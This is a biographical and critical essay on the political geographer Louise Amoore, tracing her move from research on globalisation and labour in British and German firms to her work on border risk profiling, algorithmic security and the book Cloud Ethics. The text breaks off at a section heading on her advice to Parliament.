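# Louise Amoore: the career of a political geographer who studies algorithms

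## Training and early work on globalisation and labour, 1995–2005

Louise Amoore is Professor of Political Geography at Durham University and director of its Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life. People who study artificial intelligence read her work on what algorithms do when states and companies use them to judge people, for instance at borders, and on how anyone could hold such systems to account. She wrote *Cloud Ethics* (2020) on that question and has given oral evidence to a House of Commons committee on algorithms in public decision-making (Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life, *Louise Amoore*; European Research Council, *Louise Amoore*). Political geography is the study of how power works across space, through, for example, states, borders and territory. International political economy (IPE), which she trained in, studies how politics and economic life shape each other across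 countries. An algorithm is a set of steps that turns inputs, such as travel records, into an output, such as a risk score. Machine learning means building a model by adjusting it to example data instead of writing every rule by hand.

Amoore first studied work. She spent the late 1990s asking directors, engineers and shop-floor workers at firms that made lorry parts what globalisation meant to them.

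### Newcastle and Northumbria

An older version of Durham University's *Staff Profile* lists a BA and an MA after Amoore's name, without a university or year for either. The documented record starts in 1995 in the Department of Politics at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, where Phil Daniels supervised her doctorate. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council paid for most of it with a studentship, as Amoore (1998) acknowledges in *The Social Roots of Global Change*, the thesis she submitted that October. During her final year she also taught in the Division of Government and Politics at the University of Northumbria. By the time Amoore (2002) published *Globalisation contested*, the book that grew out of the thesis, she had returned to the Newcastle department as a member of staff. The book's acknowledgements do not give the date of her return. In them she thanks Marieke de Goede,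 who later became her co-author on security.

At Newcastle, Amoore joined a group of postgraduates interested in IPE whom Barry Gills, who taught there, had brought together. They included Richard Dodgson, Paul Langley, Don Marshall and Iain Watson, and Randall Germain joined in 1996. Durham University's *Staff profile* lists "Paths to a historicized international political economy" (2000), which Amoore co-wrote with five of the group, and four papers she wrote with Langley alone: one on teaching globalisation (2001), one on rival ways of understanding it (2002), and two on "global civil society", the campaign groups, unions and charities that act across borders (2004 and 2005). The word "historicized" reflects the group's view that IPE should examine how people had made the present economic order. Much of the field took that order as given and asked how to cope with it.

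### The thesis

In the 1990s governments, management writers and many academics described globalisation as a force from outside society. They said technology and competition had changed, so states had to deregulate and firms had to become "lean" and "flexible" or fall behind. Amoore thought this account repeated a 1960s model under a new name. Clark Kerr and other theorists of "industrial society" had held that technology would move every country towards the same kind of economy, and that local institutions would slow the change for a while and then disappear. She published a version of this chapter in the journal *Global Society* in 1998.

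Amoore argues instead that people experience "global" pressure from inside institutions they already know, such as a system of wage bargaining or apprenticeship, and interpret it through them. Because these institutions came out of past political struggles, people can still change them through politics. And since competition is a permanent problem of capitalism, there is no single moment when a new way of working replaces an old one. If she is right, "there is no alternative" is a political claim, not just a description of the world economy.

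Amoore tested the idea of one global best practice by comparing Britain, which commentators held up as the model of deregulated flexibility, with Germany, which they treated as its opposite. She chose one sector, the makers of commercial vehicles and their components, because national differences seemed least likely there. These firms traded internationally, had faced the oil crises and Japanese competition, and had adopted lean production from the car industry. If firms selling similar axles and brakes into the same markets still reorganised work differently, the idea would be hard to defend.

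Amoore studied four British and three German firms, each with at least 1,500 employees. One of the German firms was a branch plant in Britain. Between November 1996 and July 1998, she interviewed directors and senior managers individually and held focus groups with production workers and union representatives. She used a loose list of themes that let participants steer the discussion.

Amoore immediately heard different views of the state from British and German managers. British managers spoke of "greenfield" sites, places with no inherited union agreements or working habits. A firm in crisis could create one by laying off its workers and re-employing them on new terms, while society bore the cost in between. German managers tended to defend their expensive arrangements as the source of their strength, and one finance director called the idea that the customer is king "ridiculous".

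Relations between firms also differed. A German manufacturer with a majority share in a Hungarian supplier exchanged workers between the two plants for six months at a time to share know-how. British managers more often measured themselves against rivals than worked with them, and sometimes the rival was a sister plant. A factory in south-west England made wire harnesses that the same corporation also made in Mexico and Brazil, and the competition discouraged the plants from sharing what they learned. Sales staff in British firms commonly had instructions to hold back an order until a particular point in the financial year, so the peaks and troughs that everyone attributed to world markets came partly from head office. This is the most telling evidence in the thesis, because it traces part of what managers experienced as a global shock to sales targets and bonus schemes.

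Contract workers in the British factories commonly reported that a firm had laid them off and taken them back three times or more, and each return brought retraining costs. German firms instead varied working hours through "hour accounts". Employees banked extra hours when orders were high and drew them down when orders fell, while the firm paid them for a standard 35-hour week. On one German metal-treating line, the works council (the elected body through which employees deal with management) co-operated with automation that cut the workforce from 25 to 2 over fifteen years, in return for a say in designing the early retirement and pay packages.

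Amoore called the British way of restructuring "fast but fragile" and the German way "slow but sticky". She expected the British model to lose its standing as best practice because it ran down the skills and goodwill it depended on. She did not want readers to copy Germany instead, since practices that grow out of a particular society cannot be transplanted. German consensus also left people out. More than four million people were unemployed, and the rate in the east was 18 per cent.

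Amoore studied only seven firms, but she made no claim to general trends, and a deliberately unfavourable case needs fewer examples than a survey. The main weakness is her access to workers. Managers in the British firms controlled whom she could meet, which kept her from some of the least visible workers, such as those on agency contracts. The German interviews were fuller and franker. She read that contrast as a finding about two workplace cultures, and it may well be one, but it also means the British evidence is thinnest on the workers most relevant to her argument about insecurity.

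### *Globalisation contested*

The book keeps the two countries and the conclusions about them but rebuilds the theory. Amoore sorts existing accounts of globalisation by what each allows a reader to notice. Many official bodies treated it as a *process* that people have no part in and can only adapt to. Critics saw it as a *project* that somebody was directing. Stephen Gill attributed it to a transnational elite, while Linda Weiss, and Paul Hirst and Grahame Thompson, held that national governments still did much of the steering. Amoore sympathised with the critics because they brought politics back into the account, but she thought they credited elites and governments with too much unity of purpose. She sees globalisation as a *practice* that exists in, and takes its meaning from, what people do, including their everyday work.

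Amoore drew on an idea from Peter Miller and Nikolas Rose, who were developing Michel Foucault's notion of "governmentality". Before a government can act on a problem, it has to describe the problem in terms that make action possible, and the description already favours certain remedies. So she stopped treating "the British model" as a fixed national character that globalisation either destroys or leaves alone, and asked how British governments had described globalisation and what that description allowed them to do.

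Tony Blair spoke of economic change as if no one had caused it, telling the World Economic Forum at Davos in 2000 that the pace of reform had to match the pace of change. Yet laws passed from 1980 onwards had restricted strikes, ended the closed shop and abolished the councils that set minimum wages. The share of British workplaces with collective bargaining fell from 60 per cent in 1984 to 29 per cent in 1998. Amoore calls the result hyperflexibility, meaning that each worker separately absorbs the ups and downs of the market. She thought it failed even in its own aim of attracting and keeping foreign investors. When Ford and Motorola announced British closures in 2000 and 2001, both planned to move the production to Germany, where labour cost more.

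"Flexi-corporatism" is her term for the German pattern, in which unions, employers' associations and government negotiate change while preserving collective agreements. For example, Helmut Kohl's government cut the sick pay entitlement from 100 to 80 per cent of net income. Engineering employers could have paid the lower rate, but after a dispute with the metalworkers' union they agreed to restore the full rate in their sector, and Gerhard Schröder's government later restored it for everyone. The employers' decision does not fit easily with the theory that global competition dictates policy. But many workers did not benefit from such agreements. Two-thirds of workers in the former East Germany did not receive the wage rises that unions had negotiated, because their employers had left the associations that signed the deals.

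Amoore applied the same reasoning to companies. IPE scholars usually wrote about the multinational as a single actor that bargains with states. In a 2000 article and again in the book, she described a "contested firm", a set of relations among managers, shareholders, lenders, suppliers and several kinds of worker, who want different things and understand globalisation differently. When a company outsources its cleaning, components and assembly, a study that covers only the legal company leaves out many of the people who do its work. Amoore divided these people into insiders, such as consultants and highly skilled staff, who can benefit from flexibility; intermediaries, such as subcontractors and employment agencies; and outsiders, such as homeworkers and temporary staff. Risk passes down from insiders to outsiders; as a contract worker at a car-parts supplier told her, "In a lean system,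 someone somewhere has to take up the slack."

Manchester University Press promoted *Globalisation contested* (2002) with an endorsement from the political scientist Andrew Gamble, who called the treatment original and the research valuable. Durham's record for the book reproduces the endorsement. Amoore thanks Gamble in the acknowledgements, so this is a friendly reader's opinion and cannot replace a critical review.

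Differences in how people in Britain and Germany describe globalisation do not show that the pressure on them differs or is weak; a factory can close whatever its workers call the cause. Amoore partly accepts this objection. She agrees that financial markets and cross-border production are real structures, but argues that societies make different choices under them. The sick-pay episode supports her, but neither it nor fieldwork from two years of the 1990s can show that such differences last. In her thesis, she had anticipated another objection, that comparing two countries exaggerates the importance of the nation-state just as bargaining was starting to cross borders. She replied that even the European Union's directive on works councils closely followed existing national arrangements. This is a fair answer for Europe, but less useful for the garment and electronics supply chains she discusses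 at the end of the book. There she relies heavily on other people's studies of homeworkers and sweatshops, alongside her own British interviews from 1998, and the outsiders remain the group she knows least at first hand.

### Resistance and risk

In 2005 Routledge published *The Global Resistance Reader*, a collection that Amoore edited. Protests against the World Trade Organisation in Seattle had by then made "anti-globalisation" a familiar label, and Amoore had already explained in her 2002 book why she distrusted a simple line between those who promote globalisation and those who resist it. Some workers help it along; for instance, a union that wins security for a company's core staff may give the company a reason to hire temporary workers to absorb shocks. She also counted as political many acts that attract little publicity, such as foot-dragging on an overstretched production line.

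Amoore published "Risk, reward and discipline at work" in the journal *Economy and Society* in 2004, a year before she and de Goede published "Governance, risk and dataveillance in the war on terror". The titles suggest a link between her work on factories and her work on the security state, and her 2002 book already contains some of the ideas they might share. One is that authorities describe an uncertain world in a way that licenses particular interventions. Another is the question of who ends up bearing a risk that somebody more powerful has passed on. The book also describes some monitoring, in the screens on factory floors that compare a plant's output with its targets. But the risk it discusses is one that workers bear, the chance that they will have no contract next month, and nobody computes it. Nothing in its account of the lorry-parts makers corresponds to the risk score, a number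 that a system attaches to a person before he or she has done anything. Amoore encountered that later, in her work on borders.

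## Security, borders and data after 11 September 2001, 2005–2015

Management consultants are a link between Amoore's work on factories and her work on security. Her 2004 article "Risk, reward and discipline at work" examined how they presented globalisation as a mixture of risks and rewards. In February 2002 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives asked a panel of consultants and technology firms how commercial risk profiling could help against terrorism. The consultancy Accenture said that with such techniques in place the attacks of 11 September 2001 "could have been predicted and averted". As in the lorry-parts industry, this description of the problem favoured one remedy, but here those describing it also sold the remedy.

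Amoore also moved from politics to geography. In 2002 she worked in Newcastle's politics department, and by March 2006 her papers listed her in Durham's geography department. Durham's profiles of her don't date the move or her promotion to professor. Her publisher's undated author note for her 2013 book calls her Professor of Political Geography and lists nothing later than the book, so she was probably a professor by then or soon after.

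Marieke de Goede, whom Amoore had thanked in 2002 as "a challenging scholar and good neighbour", studied finance. In 2003 she published on hawala, an informal way of sending money abroad that governments had begun to treat as a channel for funding terrorism. Their first joint article was *Governance, risk and dataveillance in the war on terror* (Amoore and De Goede, 2005). "Dataveillance" means watching people through the records they leave, such as payments and bookings.

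### The biometric border

Amoore's first full case was US-VISIT (United States Visitor and Immigrant Status Indicator Technology), a programme that collected digital photographs and fingerprints from foreign visitors. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security hired a group led by Accenture to build it. The contract ran for five years with five one-year options, and officials said it could be worth up to $10 billion, according to the security news site OODA Loop. In *Biometric borders*, Amoore (2006) calls it a $10 billion project, although that figure was the contract's maximum value, not a fixed price. She had support from the British Academy, and in November 2004 she interviewed privacy advocates in Washington and immigration lawyers.

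Amoore was less interested in the fingerprints themselves than in the data they gave access to. US-VISIT was to connect more than twenty existing databases, including entry and exit records, airline passenger lists, files on foreign students and a watch list with links to Interpol. By checking these against visa applications and passenger lists, the software could assign travellers a level of risk before they arrived. Accenture advertised this as making border guards "the last line of defense, not the first". Amoore calls this arrangement the biometric border, meaning border control that works through bodily identifiers and the data linked to them, often far from the frontier.

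Her argument starts from governments' wish for borders that were open to business and closed to threats. Risk profiling seemed to offer both, because it sorted travellers in advance. Tom Ridge, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had enrolled in a scheme that gave low-risk passengers quick passage for a fingerprint or iris scan, usually with no further checks. People who regularly crossed from Mexico could also hand over biometric data for faster passage, but for them this was the start of continuous checking. Officials there were trying out cards with radio tags that could track the holder inside the United States.

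People trust a fingerprint because it does not change, and Amoore thought this trust spread to everything stored alongside it. A match shows that the same finger has touched two scanners, but not that the travel history in the file is correct or that an analyst has interpreted it correctly. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center told her that such systems left people "having to dispute their own identity". In April 2004 a coalition of civil liberties and immigrant groups wrote to the department to ask how anyone could challenge a false hit that led to detention or deportation.

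Finally, the authority to decide who looks suspicious spreads to contractors and then to the public. A Seattle company offered a free download for pocket computers that showed photographs of wanted terrorists and let users call the FBI with one touch. After the London bombings of July 2005, the British government asked people to consider whether anyone they met, at work or socially, might be planning an attack.

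Much of the article's evidence about the technology is sales material. Amoore quotes an Accenture consultant saying that the firm's system would check a passenger's associates and ask about flying lessons and fertiliser. The quotation comes from a December 2001 magazine article on airline security, published more than two years before the contract, so it shows what the firm hoped to sell, not what US-VISIT did. The trade press was more careful at the time. *Accenture's $10 billion contract for a border-control system hinges on emerging technology*, in InformationWeek, reported that the project also depended on difficult integration. Amoore herself warned that critics who exaggerate the power of these systems help to sell them, and she noted that face recognition had produced false hits that clustered on black and Asian faces. The article is a good guide to what officials wanted but has little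 on what guards did with the results.

The idea of a border detached from the frontier also appeared beyond this one programme. Côté-Boucher (2008), in *The Diffuse Border*, described Canada's "smart border" as extending both outside and inside the country's geographical edge. Her article appeared in an issue of *Surveillance & Society* that Amoore co-edited.

Amoore valued the legal campaigns but thought they did not challenge the main assumption, that a correct line exists between safe and dangerous travellers. A campaigner who shows that the system has wrongly flagged someone still accepts that assumption. She looked for a deeper challenge in art. The artist Heath Bunting documented his crossings of twenty borders without papers and published the guide online. Visitors from most of the global south could open it freely, while those from Britain, the United States or Europe had to apply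 to him and establish their credentials. This neatly reversed the usual border restrictions, although Amoore gives no sign that it changed any policy.

### People and money: the "Data Wars" project

In their joint work, Amoore studied the movement of people across borders and de Goede studied the movement of money through banks. They found that in both cases officials took records made for another purpose, such as airline bookings or bank transfers, and searched them for signs of a future attack. This is pre-emption, or acting against a possible event before there is evidence that it will happen. The subtitle of *Transactions after 9/11* (2008), "the banal face of the preemptive strike", links these checks to military pre-emption. The article also compares the rules of data mining with guilt by association. In the same year, Amoore and de Goede edited the collection *Risk and the War on Terror*.

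Amoore had two grants from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). "Contested Borders" (2007–09) was part of a programme on public action outside government. "Data Wars" (2008–12) dealt with the European side of the war on terror, and Durham University ran it jointly with the University of Amsterdam, where de Goede worked. The ESRC and its Dutch counterpart funded the project, for which Durham lists £262,208.50.

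Alexandra Hall and Mara Wesseling also worked on "Data Wars", and Hall co-wrote work on border screening with Amoore. Their "Taking people apart" (2009) compares screening with anatomy because the system divides a person into pieces and gives each piece a degree of risk. Amoore and Hall also wrote two articles on art, security and resistance, "Border theatre" (2010) and "The clown at the gates of the camp" (2013).

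### From the checkout to the risk flag

In *Algorithmic War*, Amoore (2009) traces the rules to a lunch in the summer of 1992 between Rakesh Agrawal, a researcher at IBM, and a senior executive of the retailer Marks & Spencer, which had huge records of what its customers bought together. In 1993, Agrawal and two colleagues published a method for finding "association rules" in such records. A typical use was to calculate what proportion of the baskets that contain bread and butter also contain milk. If the proportion is high, the shop can act on it, for instance by moving the shelves, without knowing why people buy these things together.

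By 2004 Agrawal and his team were presenting the same technique as a contribution to homeland security. The rules still took the form "if this, and this, then that", but the last part was now a risk flag on a border guard's screen instead of a likely purchase.

In an invented example, 100,000 passengers arrive in a month and 100 of them are smuggling. Analysts write a rule: if the ticket is one-way, and the passenger paid cash, and the booking is less than five days old, then flag. The rule flags 200 passengers, of whom 10 are smugglers. Searching a flagged passenger is therefore fifty times as likely to catch a smuggler as searching a passenger chosen at random (1 in 20 rather than 1 in 1,000). But the rule also flags 190 innocent passengers and misses 90 smugglers.

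Customs officers can use past seizures to decide what might indicate smuggling. There have been very few terrorist attacks, so somebody has to choose the conditions for flagging a possible terrorist largely by judgement. Amoore's main objection is that the guard can't see this judgement. The flag looks like the result of a neutral calculation, although suspicions about a religion or a country of origin went into the rule.

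Border security also borrowed hardware from commerce. Shops and manufacturers used radio tags to follow goods through the supply chain, and the US government tested the same tags in visitors' border forms. When Accenture bid for US-VISIT, it built a mock land crossing and drove officials through it with tags attached to their passports. The scanner read all four tags even though the car left the ground at a speed bump.

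Amoore calls all this "algorithmic war". Following Michel Foucault, she means that war's division between "us" and a threatening "them" continues in ordinary administration. The phrase captures the hostility built into some of the rules, but it is easily applied too broadly. The article discusses both an automated toll booth and a cluster bomb, and a reader may reasonably want more than a shared supplier or a similar logic before putting them in one category.

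### Data derivatives

In 2009 Amoore interviewed software designers and officials who wrote the rules for e-Borders, a screening programme Britain was building. *Data derivatives* (Amoore, 2011) describes two settings. In the "offline" room, designers, customs and immigration officers, police and counter-terrorism staff worked out rules through rapid questions and answers about, for example, what age range suited a drug route and whether the seating pattern mattered. At the border, a guard received the result in "real time".

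She named that result a data derivative, by analogy with financial derivatives, which let traders gain or lose on the price of an asset without owning it. A data derivative is a risk flag inferred from associations among fragments of data, and officials can similarly pass it on and act on it without keeping the fragments. One of her illustrations is roughly a rule to detain any passenger who has travelled to Pakistan, stayed over three months, and had the flight paid for by somebody else. No single item is incriminating, but the inference fills the gaps between them and concerns what the person might do rather than what they have done.

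The rules also contained no fixed definition of normal behaviour. An official told Amoore about a customs officer who could see that an odd journey, with several legs between sea ports and a cash payment, was just a contract seaman going home. The designers wanted to encode that kind of intuition. She calls the outcome a "mobile norm". What counts as abnormal depends on the route, the day and the hour, and the team keeps adjusting it.

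Amoore's best evidence is a rule that flagged the wrong people. It selected passengers with a one-way ticket that a third party had bought less than five days before travel, and false alarms clustered on routes to ski resorts. The passengers were injured skiers whose insurers were flying them home. The designers added the route as a further condition. Amoore concludes that pointing out errors is a weak form of criticism, because the designers use each error to improve the next rule.

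Amoore is right about the designers' attitude, but errors still matter. A person detained by mistake still misses the flight. A critic could also ask how many people a rule stops for each one it rightly stops, and whether that figure improves. Amoore gives no such figures for e-Borders, so readers cannot tell from her account whether the programme worked well.

She drew a similar conclusion about privacy law. European negotiators had reduced the passenger data that airlines passed to the United States from 34 items to 19, and Canada's privacy commissioner had excluded in-flight meals, which can suggest a passenger's religion. Amoore thought such limits failed to address the problem, since the system could discard the data and keep the flag. One e-Borders designer described the work as "throwing away an item of data" that did not help the decision. Her argument identifies a real gap in laws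 that mainly control storage, but she overstates it. Limiting collection does remove some rules, because a rule about meals cannot run without data about meals, although analysts may find a substitute.

The financial analogy is limited because a trader who misjudges a derivative loses money, whereas the team behind a bad risk flag suffers no comparable loss and the traveller bears the consequences. Amoore's earlier work on factories offers a closer comparison, since there too risk had passed down to the people least able to refuse it.

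She ends with the guard who reads off a flag. The philosopher Jacques Derrida held that merely applying a rule is not making a decision, because a real decision involves facing what one cannot know. On this view the guard has decided nothing, and the people who did exercise judgement, in the offline room, never meet the passenger. Amoore wants critics to examine the choices that go into the rule, including the possible futures it excludes. She does not propose putting a wiser human at the desk.

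### *The Politics of Possibility*

Amoore (2013) brought these arguments together in *The Politics of Possibility*, which Duke University Press published in November 2013. The book is about events of low probability and high consequence, such as a terrorist attack, a flood or a financial collapse. Insurers can price fire cover because thousands of houses have burned and they know how often it happens, but there is no useful frequency for a new kind of attack. She argues that after 2001 authorities stopped treating this as a reason for restraint and looked for ways to act on any event they could imagine, however improbable.

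The methods came from commerce, where companies already had a similar problem. A retailer wants to reach people it has never met who may be inclined to buy. In a 2018 interview with Krystian Woznicki, *The politics of artificial intelligence*, Amoore summed up the book's history as the move from this "unknown consumer" to the "unknown terrorist", a person the state has not yet encountered who may be inclined to attack. The same software can search for either. One of her examples is a program that searched for hidden relationships between people. Las Vegas casinos used it first, and US justice and intelligence agencies later adopted it for counter-terrorism.

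The phrase "beyond probability" in the book's subtitle holds up better as a claim about government than as one about mathematics. The claim about government is that officials became willing to act on a much weaker connection than a court or an insurer would accept. The mathematics still relied on probability. Agrawal's association rules are counts of how often things have occurred together, and Amoore herself had called them probabilistic in 2009.

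Critics can also question how new automated security decisions were. *Decisions at the data border*, an article that draws on Amoore's work, treats the argument over them as the latest form of an old tension between rule and judgement. Officials applied rules to travellers long before computers. On this view, a guard who follows a computer's flag resembles one who followed a manual, and Amoore's contrast between a real decision and an automated one may overstate how much judgement guards used in the past. Her account of the mobile norm better supports the claim of novelty, because a traveller could in principle read a manual, but no one can look up a rule that changes from flight to flight.

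Political theorists and security scholars received the book well. Colin Koopman praised its combination of theory and evidence, and Maj Grasten found it "empirically rich and nuanced", though both are quoted on Duke's page for the book, and publishers select favourable comments. *Risk, Commerce, Authority* (Hoijtink 2014) reviewed it for the philosophy journal *Krisis*. Marijn Hoijtink was then a doctoral student in political science at Amsterdam, where she also studied the convergence of security and commerce.

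In the last chapter Amoore had argued that life always contains more than a system can calculate, and she based her hopes for politics on what systems cannot calculate. By 2018 she was less sure, and told Woznicki that machine learning might threaten even this, because its designers were trying to bring the incalculable into the model.

### The fellowship and *Algorithmic Life*

From 2012 to 2015 Amoore held a leadership fellowship in Global Uncertainties, a programme of the UK research councils. Her project, "Securing Against Future Events", examined how inferred futures become the basis for calculating security risks. Durham University lists £375,975 for the project and £50,000 in additional funds, both under 2013. The fellowship led to *Algorithmic Life: Calculative Devices in the Age of Big Data* (2015), a collection she edited with Volha Piotukh. That year the two also published "Life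 beyond big data" in *Economy and Society*. Its subtitle, "governing with little analytics", shifts the emphasis from the quantity of data to the tools people use on it.

*Datawars* (Amoore and de Goede, 2021) revisited the pair's joint work twenty years after the attacks. They thought that the enthusiasm for algorithmic decisions had made people forget how much of it began with counter-terrorism, and they quoted Agrawal proposing that characteristics such as "financial support, Islamic leaders" could go into the rules. By their account, security agencies relied in the first decade after 2001 on association rules of the kind that the e-Borders team had argued over. In the second decade, neural networks, a form of machine learning, increasingly generated the rules. A lawyer who suspects discrimination can ask whoever wrote a rule why it mentions Pakistan. Amoore and de Goede left open how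 anyone could intervene when an algorithm keeps adjusting its criteria for who is suspicious.

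## Cloud Ethics, public advice and honours, 2016–2023

By 2017 Amoore thought machine learning was replacing hand-written rules like those of e-Borders. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017) records her telling MPs that this was the key change in a decade of her research and that machine learning algorithms were already in wide use. Much of her work in these years is about who can answer for a decision when nobody wrote the rule behind it.

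### From data centres to neural networks

Writers on the politics of cloud computing often focused on where data centres were and which courts had jurisdiction over them. In "Cloud Geographies" (2018), Amoore calls this approach "Cloud I". Location matters, but a state that moves all its data within its borders can still run the same analysis on them. Amoore calls this analysis, which finds patterns in more data than a person could look through, "Cloud II". She compares it to the cloud chamber, a sealed box of vapour in which physicists a century ago tracked subatomic particles. They saw only the trail of droplets that condensed along a particle's path, not the particle itself, just as an analyst sees only what the software has brought out.

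"Doubt and the Algorithm" (2019) and the chapter on doubt in her next book draw on Richard Feynman, the physicist who helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Amoore sees a similar loss of doubt in machine learning, where a model may contain millions of uncertain weightings but the user receives only one number.

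At the 2017 hearing she said she held a Leverhulme Major Research Fellowship on the ethics of the algorithm, which became the subject of that book. Durham University lists the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that pays for research, among her funders but does not date the fellowship.

Amoore did fieldwork with people who build and use these models. One group of designers supplied algorithms for surgical robots, for recognising people by their walk and for detecting gambling addiction. They set a target between 0 and 1 and adjusted the model until its output came close, which they called "playing with" or "tuning" it. A tiny change to the weights in one layer of a neural network could shift the output greatly. In *Why Machine Learning is Political with Louise Amoore*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot, she recalls a computer scientist who worked on both gait recognition and medical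 diagnosis and who told her that "we need to know what good looks like" before a model can pick out a threat.

She also interviewed an experienced surgeon who removed tumours with a robot. The surgeon no longer distinguished between the robot's instruments, its software and her own skill. Amoore told Woznicki that she followed surgery partly because the same families of algorithms guide autonomous weapons and vehicles.

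### The argument of *Cloud Ethics*

Duke University Press published *Cloud Ethics* in 2020. One of its cases is Baltimore in 2015, after Freddie Gray died from injuries suffered in police custody. Software searched social media for signs of unrest, including the words on placards in photographs, and the authorities kept high-school students off buses to the protest. Beyond privacy, Amoore worries that a new political demand, which nobody has recognised yet, has little chance if software has already sorted the people who might make it.

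Her main claim is that such systems judge a person through other people's data. They do this using attributes, which are features that an algorithm has learned to recognise in data and assigns to a person, object or scene. In one of her examples, police keep a young man in a cell because software rates him likely to abscond. The software measures how close fragments of his data lie to patterns it has learned from a vast number of strangers, whereas nineteenth-century statisticians would have compared him with an average man.

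The score leads to action only when it crosses a threshold, which somebody has to choose. In an invented example, a model scores 1,000 arriving passengers between 0 and 1, and officers search everyone who scores 0.7 or more. They search 30 people and find contraband on 5. A passenger called Ana scores 0.64 and walks through. If a manager had set the threshold at 0.6, officers using the same data would have searched 80 people and found contraband on 7. They would have searched 48 more innocent people, including Ana. If the threshold stayed at 0.7 but the designers retrained the model on a different month's passengers, Ana's score could rise to 0.72, and officers would then stop her because of what other people did.

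Amoore often heard police operators and analysts say some version of "I can just move the threshold if I don't find a useful output". In the book she doubts that a better setting would solve the political problem, since the model would still reduce an uncertain future to something officials can act on. But the threshold is also the easiest part of the system to govern, because it is a single number and a regulator could require a police force to record who changed it, when and why.

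Amoore also rejects the idea that designers could remove bias from algorithms. A neural network has to weight some information more heavily than the rest, and designers told her they regard bias in this sense as a tool. At the 2017 hearing Nick Jennings, professor of artificial intelligence at Imperial College London, disagreed. He said that a learning algorithm is not inherently biased, although it may give biased results if it is trained on biased data. Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute thought the panel was using "bias" to mean two different things. A model that detects terrorists is in a sense biased towards terrorists, but the public worries about unfair discrimination.

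Weller's distinction weakens Amoore's argument, because showing that every model needs weights doesn't show that every model must treat black people worse. Amoore cited the researcher Joy Buolamwini, who made a white mask because widely used face-recognition algorithms did not recognise her black face. Better training data can reduce that fault. Amoore's argument about proxies is stronger. She told the MPs about American research on software that predicts the outcomes of trials. Removing race from the input did not remove it from the results, because the software could learn much the same thing from postcodes and past patterns of crime. It is impossible to delete everything that correlates with race, so someone has to decide how much disparity to accept.

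Many critics want companies to "open the black box" by disclosing how their systems work. McElroy's review *Cloud Ethics* contrasts them with Amoore, who told MPs that full transparency was impossible and probably undesirable. The image-recognition network AlexNet has 60 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and she asked what a court would do with them. The designers she interviewed could explain how they adjusted a network but not why its output then shifted. Finding an author doesn't help much either, because people download, retrain and reuse algorithms until nobody can trace where they came from.

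Jennings replied that some algorithms can be transparent, and Amoore was less absolute when she discussed a real case. Durham Constabulary used a program called Hart to estimate whether people in custody would reoffend. The force named the type of algorithm and the training data, and admitted that it accepted more false alarms to miss fewer dangerous people. Amoore praised it for these disclosures, none of which required anyone to read millions of parameters.

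Amoore proposes the "partial account" in place of full transparency. The idea comes from the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that people can never completely explain themselves either. Cloud ethics starts from this shared limit and involves asking how a system produced its output, what it left out, and what else it could have produced. Amoore's evidence to the MPs shows that the comparison with people is limited. A barrister can ask an eyewitness "How did you arrive at that judgment?", but barristers she had worked with, whose clients faced risk profiles built from other people's behaviour, had to ask her team to explain the logic.

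Her use of the word "accountability" also changed. In 2017 she told the committee that accountability was needed rather than transparency. A year later she told Woznicki that the designers' adjustments involved neither, and by 2021 she was arguing that algorithms "cannot be rendered accountable as such". The difference is partly one of vocabulary, because in 2017 she had already explained accountability as asking how something could have been decided differently. But a reader who knows only the later work could easily think she wanted less scrutiny.

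Amoore most wants to recover the alternatives that a single output hides. She studied literature and languages before politics, and here she draws on the novelist John Fowles, who wrote of the trace that a rejected alternative leaves in a text. Every weight in a network could have been different, but the user sees only one optimised answer. On the podcast, she applied this idea to the pandemic. She said that when officials present a model's result as the solution, the public loses the chance to discuss whether other models might have led to fewer deaths.

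Keeping a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves the output, does not necessarily restore the alternatives. Some oncologists told Amoore they worried about treatment scores because they could not see how the model had reached them. Her research suggested that such scores make it harder for a doctor to decide against them. Although she doesn't think human judgement is reliable either, she values it because a judge or border guard who knows a decision is uncertain may leave room for a different one.

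### Five readers and a reply

Dwyer, O'Grady and colleagues (2021) discussed *Cloud Ethics* in a forum in the *AAG Review of Books*, after a session planned for the American Association of Geographers' 2020 meeting was cancelled because of the pandemic. They were friendly readers. Andrew Dwyer worked in Amoore's department, and Pip Thornton remembered Amoore suggesting that she submit a thesis chapter as a poem. All five praised the book but also raised objections.

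Emily Gilbert, a geographer at Toronto, found it unclear how Amoore's approach would deal with racial bias. She feared that focusing so much on the opacity of algorithms would distract from holding anyone to account for their effects. She also doubted that exposing an algorithm as partial and unruly does anything to stop it, since armies invest in AI partly because they see potential in that unruliness. Thornton wanted more discussion of profit. Amoore had argued that code has no single author who could answer for it, and Thornton replied that capital had taken the author's place.

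Dwyer asked how a statistical anomaly becomes a social judgement that somebody is abnormal, and whether some forms of recognition are more harmful than others. Nathaniel O'Grady thought scandals get most of the attention and wanted to know about ordinary encounters, such as making a playlist or tapping a travel card. Till Straube enjoyed Amoore's play on words like "bias" and "weight", but asked how much of it was method rather than style. He also noticed that her technical descriptions rely on quotations and move quickly to whatever suits the argument, and he found her idea that an algorithm's doubt is "embodied" too vague.

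In her reply, which Dwyer and O'Grady printed with the reviews, Amoore agreed that she had not made technology companies the main place to look for accountability. She thought a company's withdrawal could give a false impression of progress. Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used their company's image recognition. Amoore wrote that their protest was necessary but did little about Dex-Net, a seemingly harmless object-recognition algorithm funded by both Google and the US Department of Defense. She replied to Straube that computer scientists have no special insight into ideas such as clustering and inference, which social scientists have long studied.

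Amoore took Gilbert's question "very seriously" and said that partial accounts would give people more places to challenge an algorithm. This does not really answer the question, because a traveller whom officers have wrongly detained needs a particular body that must respond, not just more places to raise questions. She called the public registers of algorithms in Helsinki and Amsterdam important but insufficient, without saying what would be sufficient. As an example of resistance, she pointed to her *Guardian* article of August 2020 on the students who opposed the algorithm that had set their A-level grades. The government dropped those grades because of a protest, so the case offers no procedure that a regulator could repeat.

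An engineer could apply her approach by recording which features, training data and thresholds the team considered and rejected. Amoore does not describe this practice in the reply, and Straube observed that the book offers no systematic method for assessing algorithms, though Amoore's evidence to Parliament was more practical.

### Advice to Parliament

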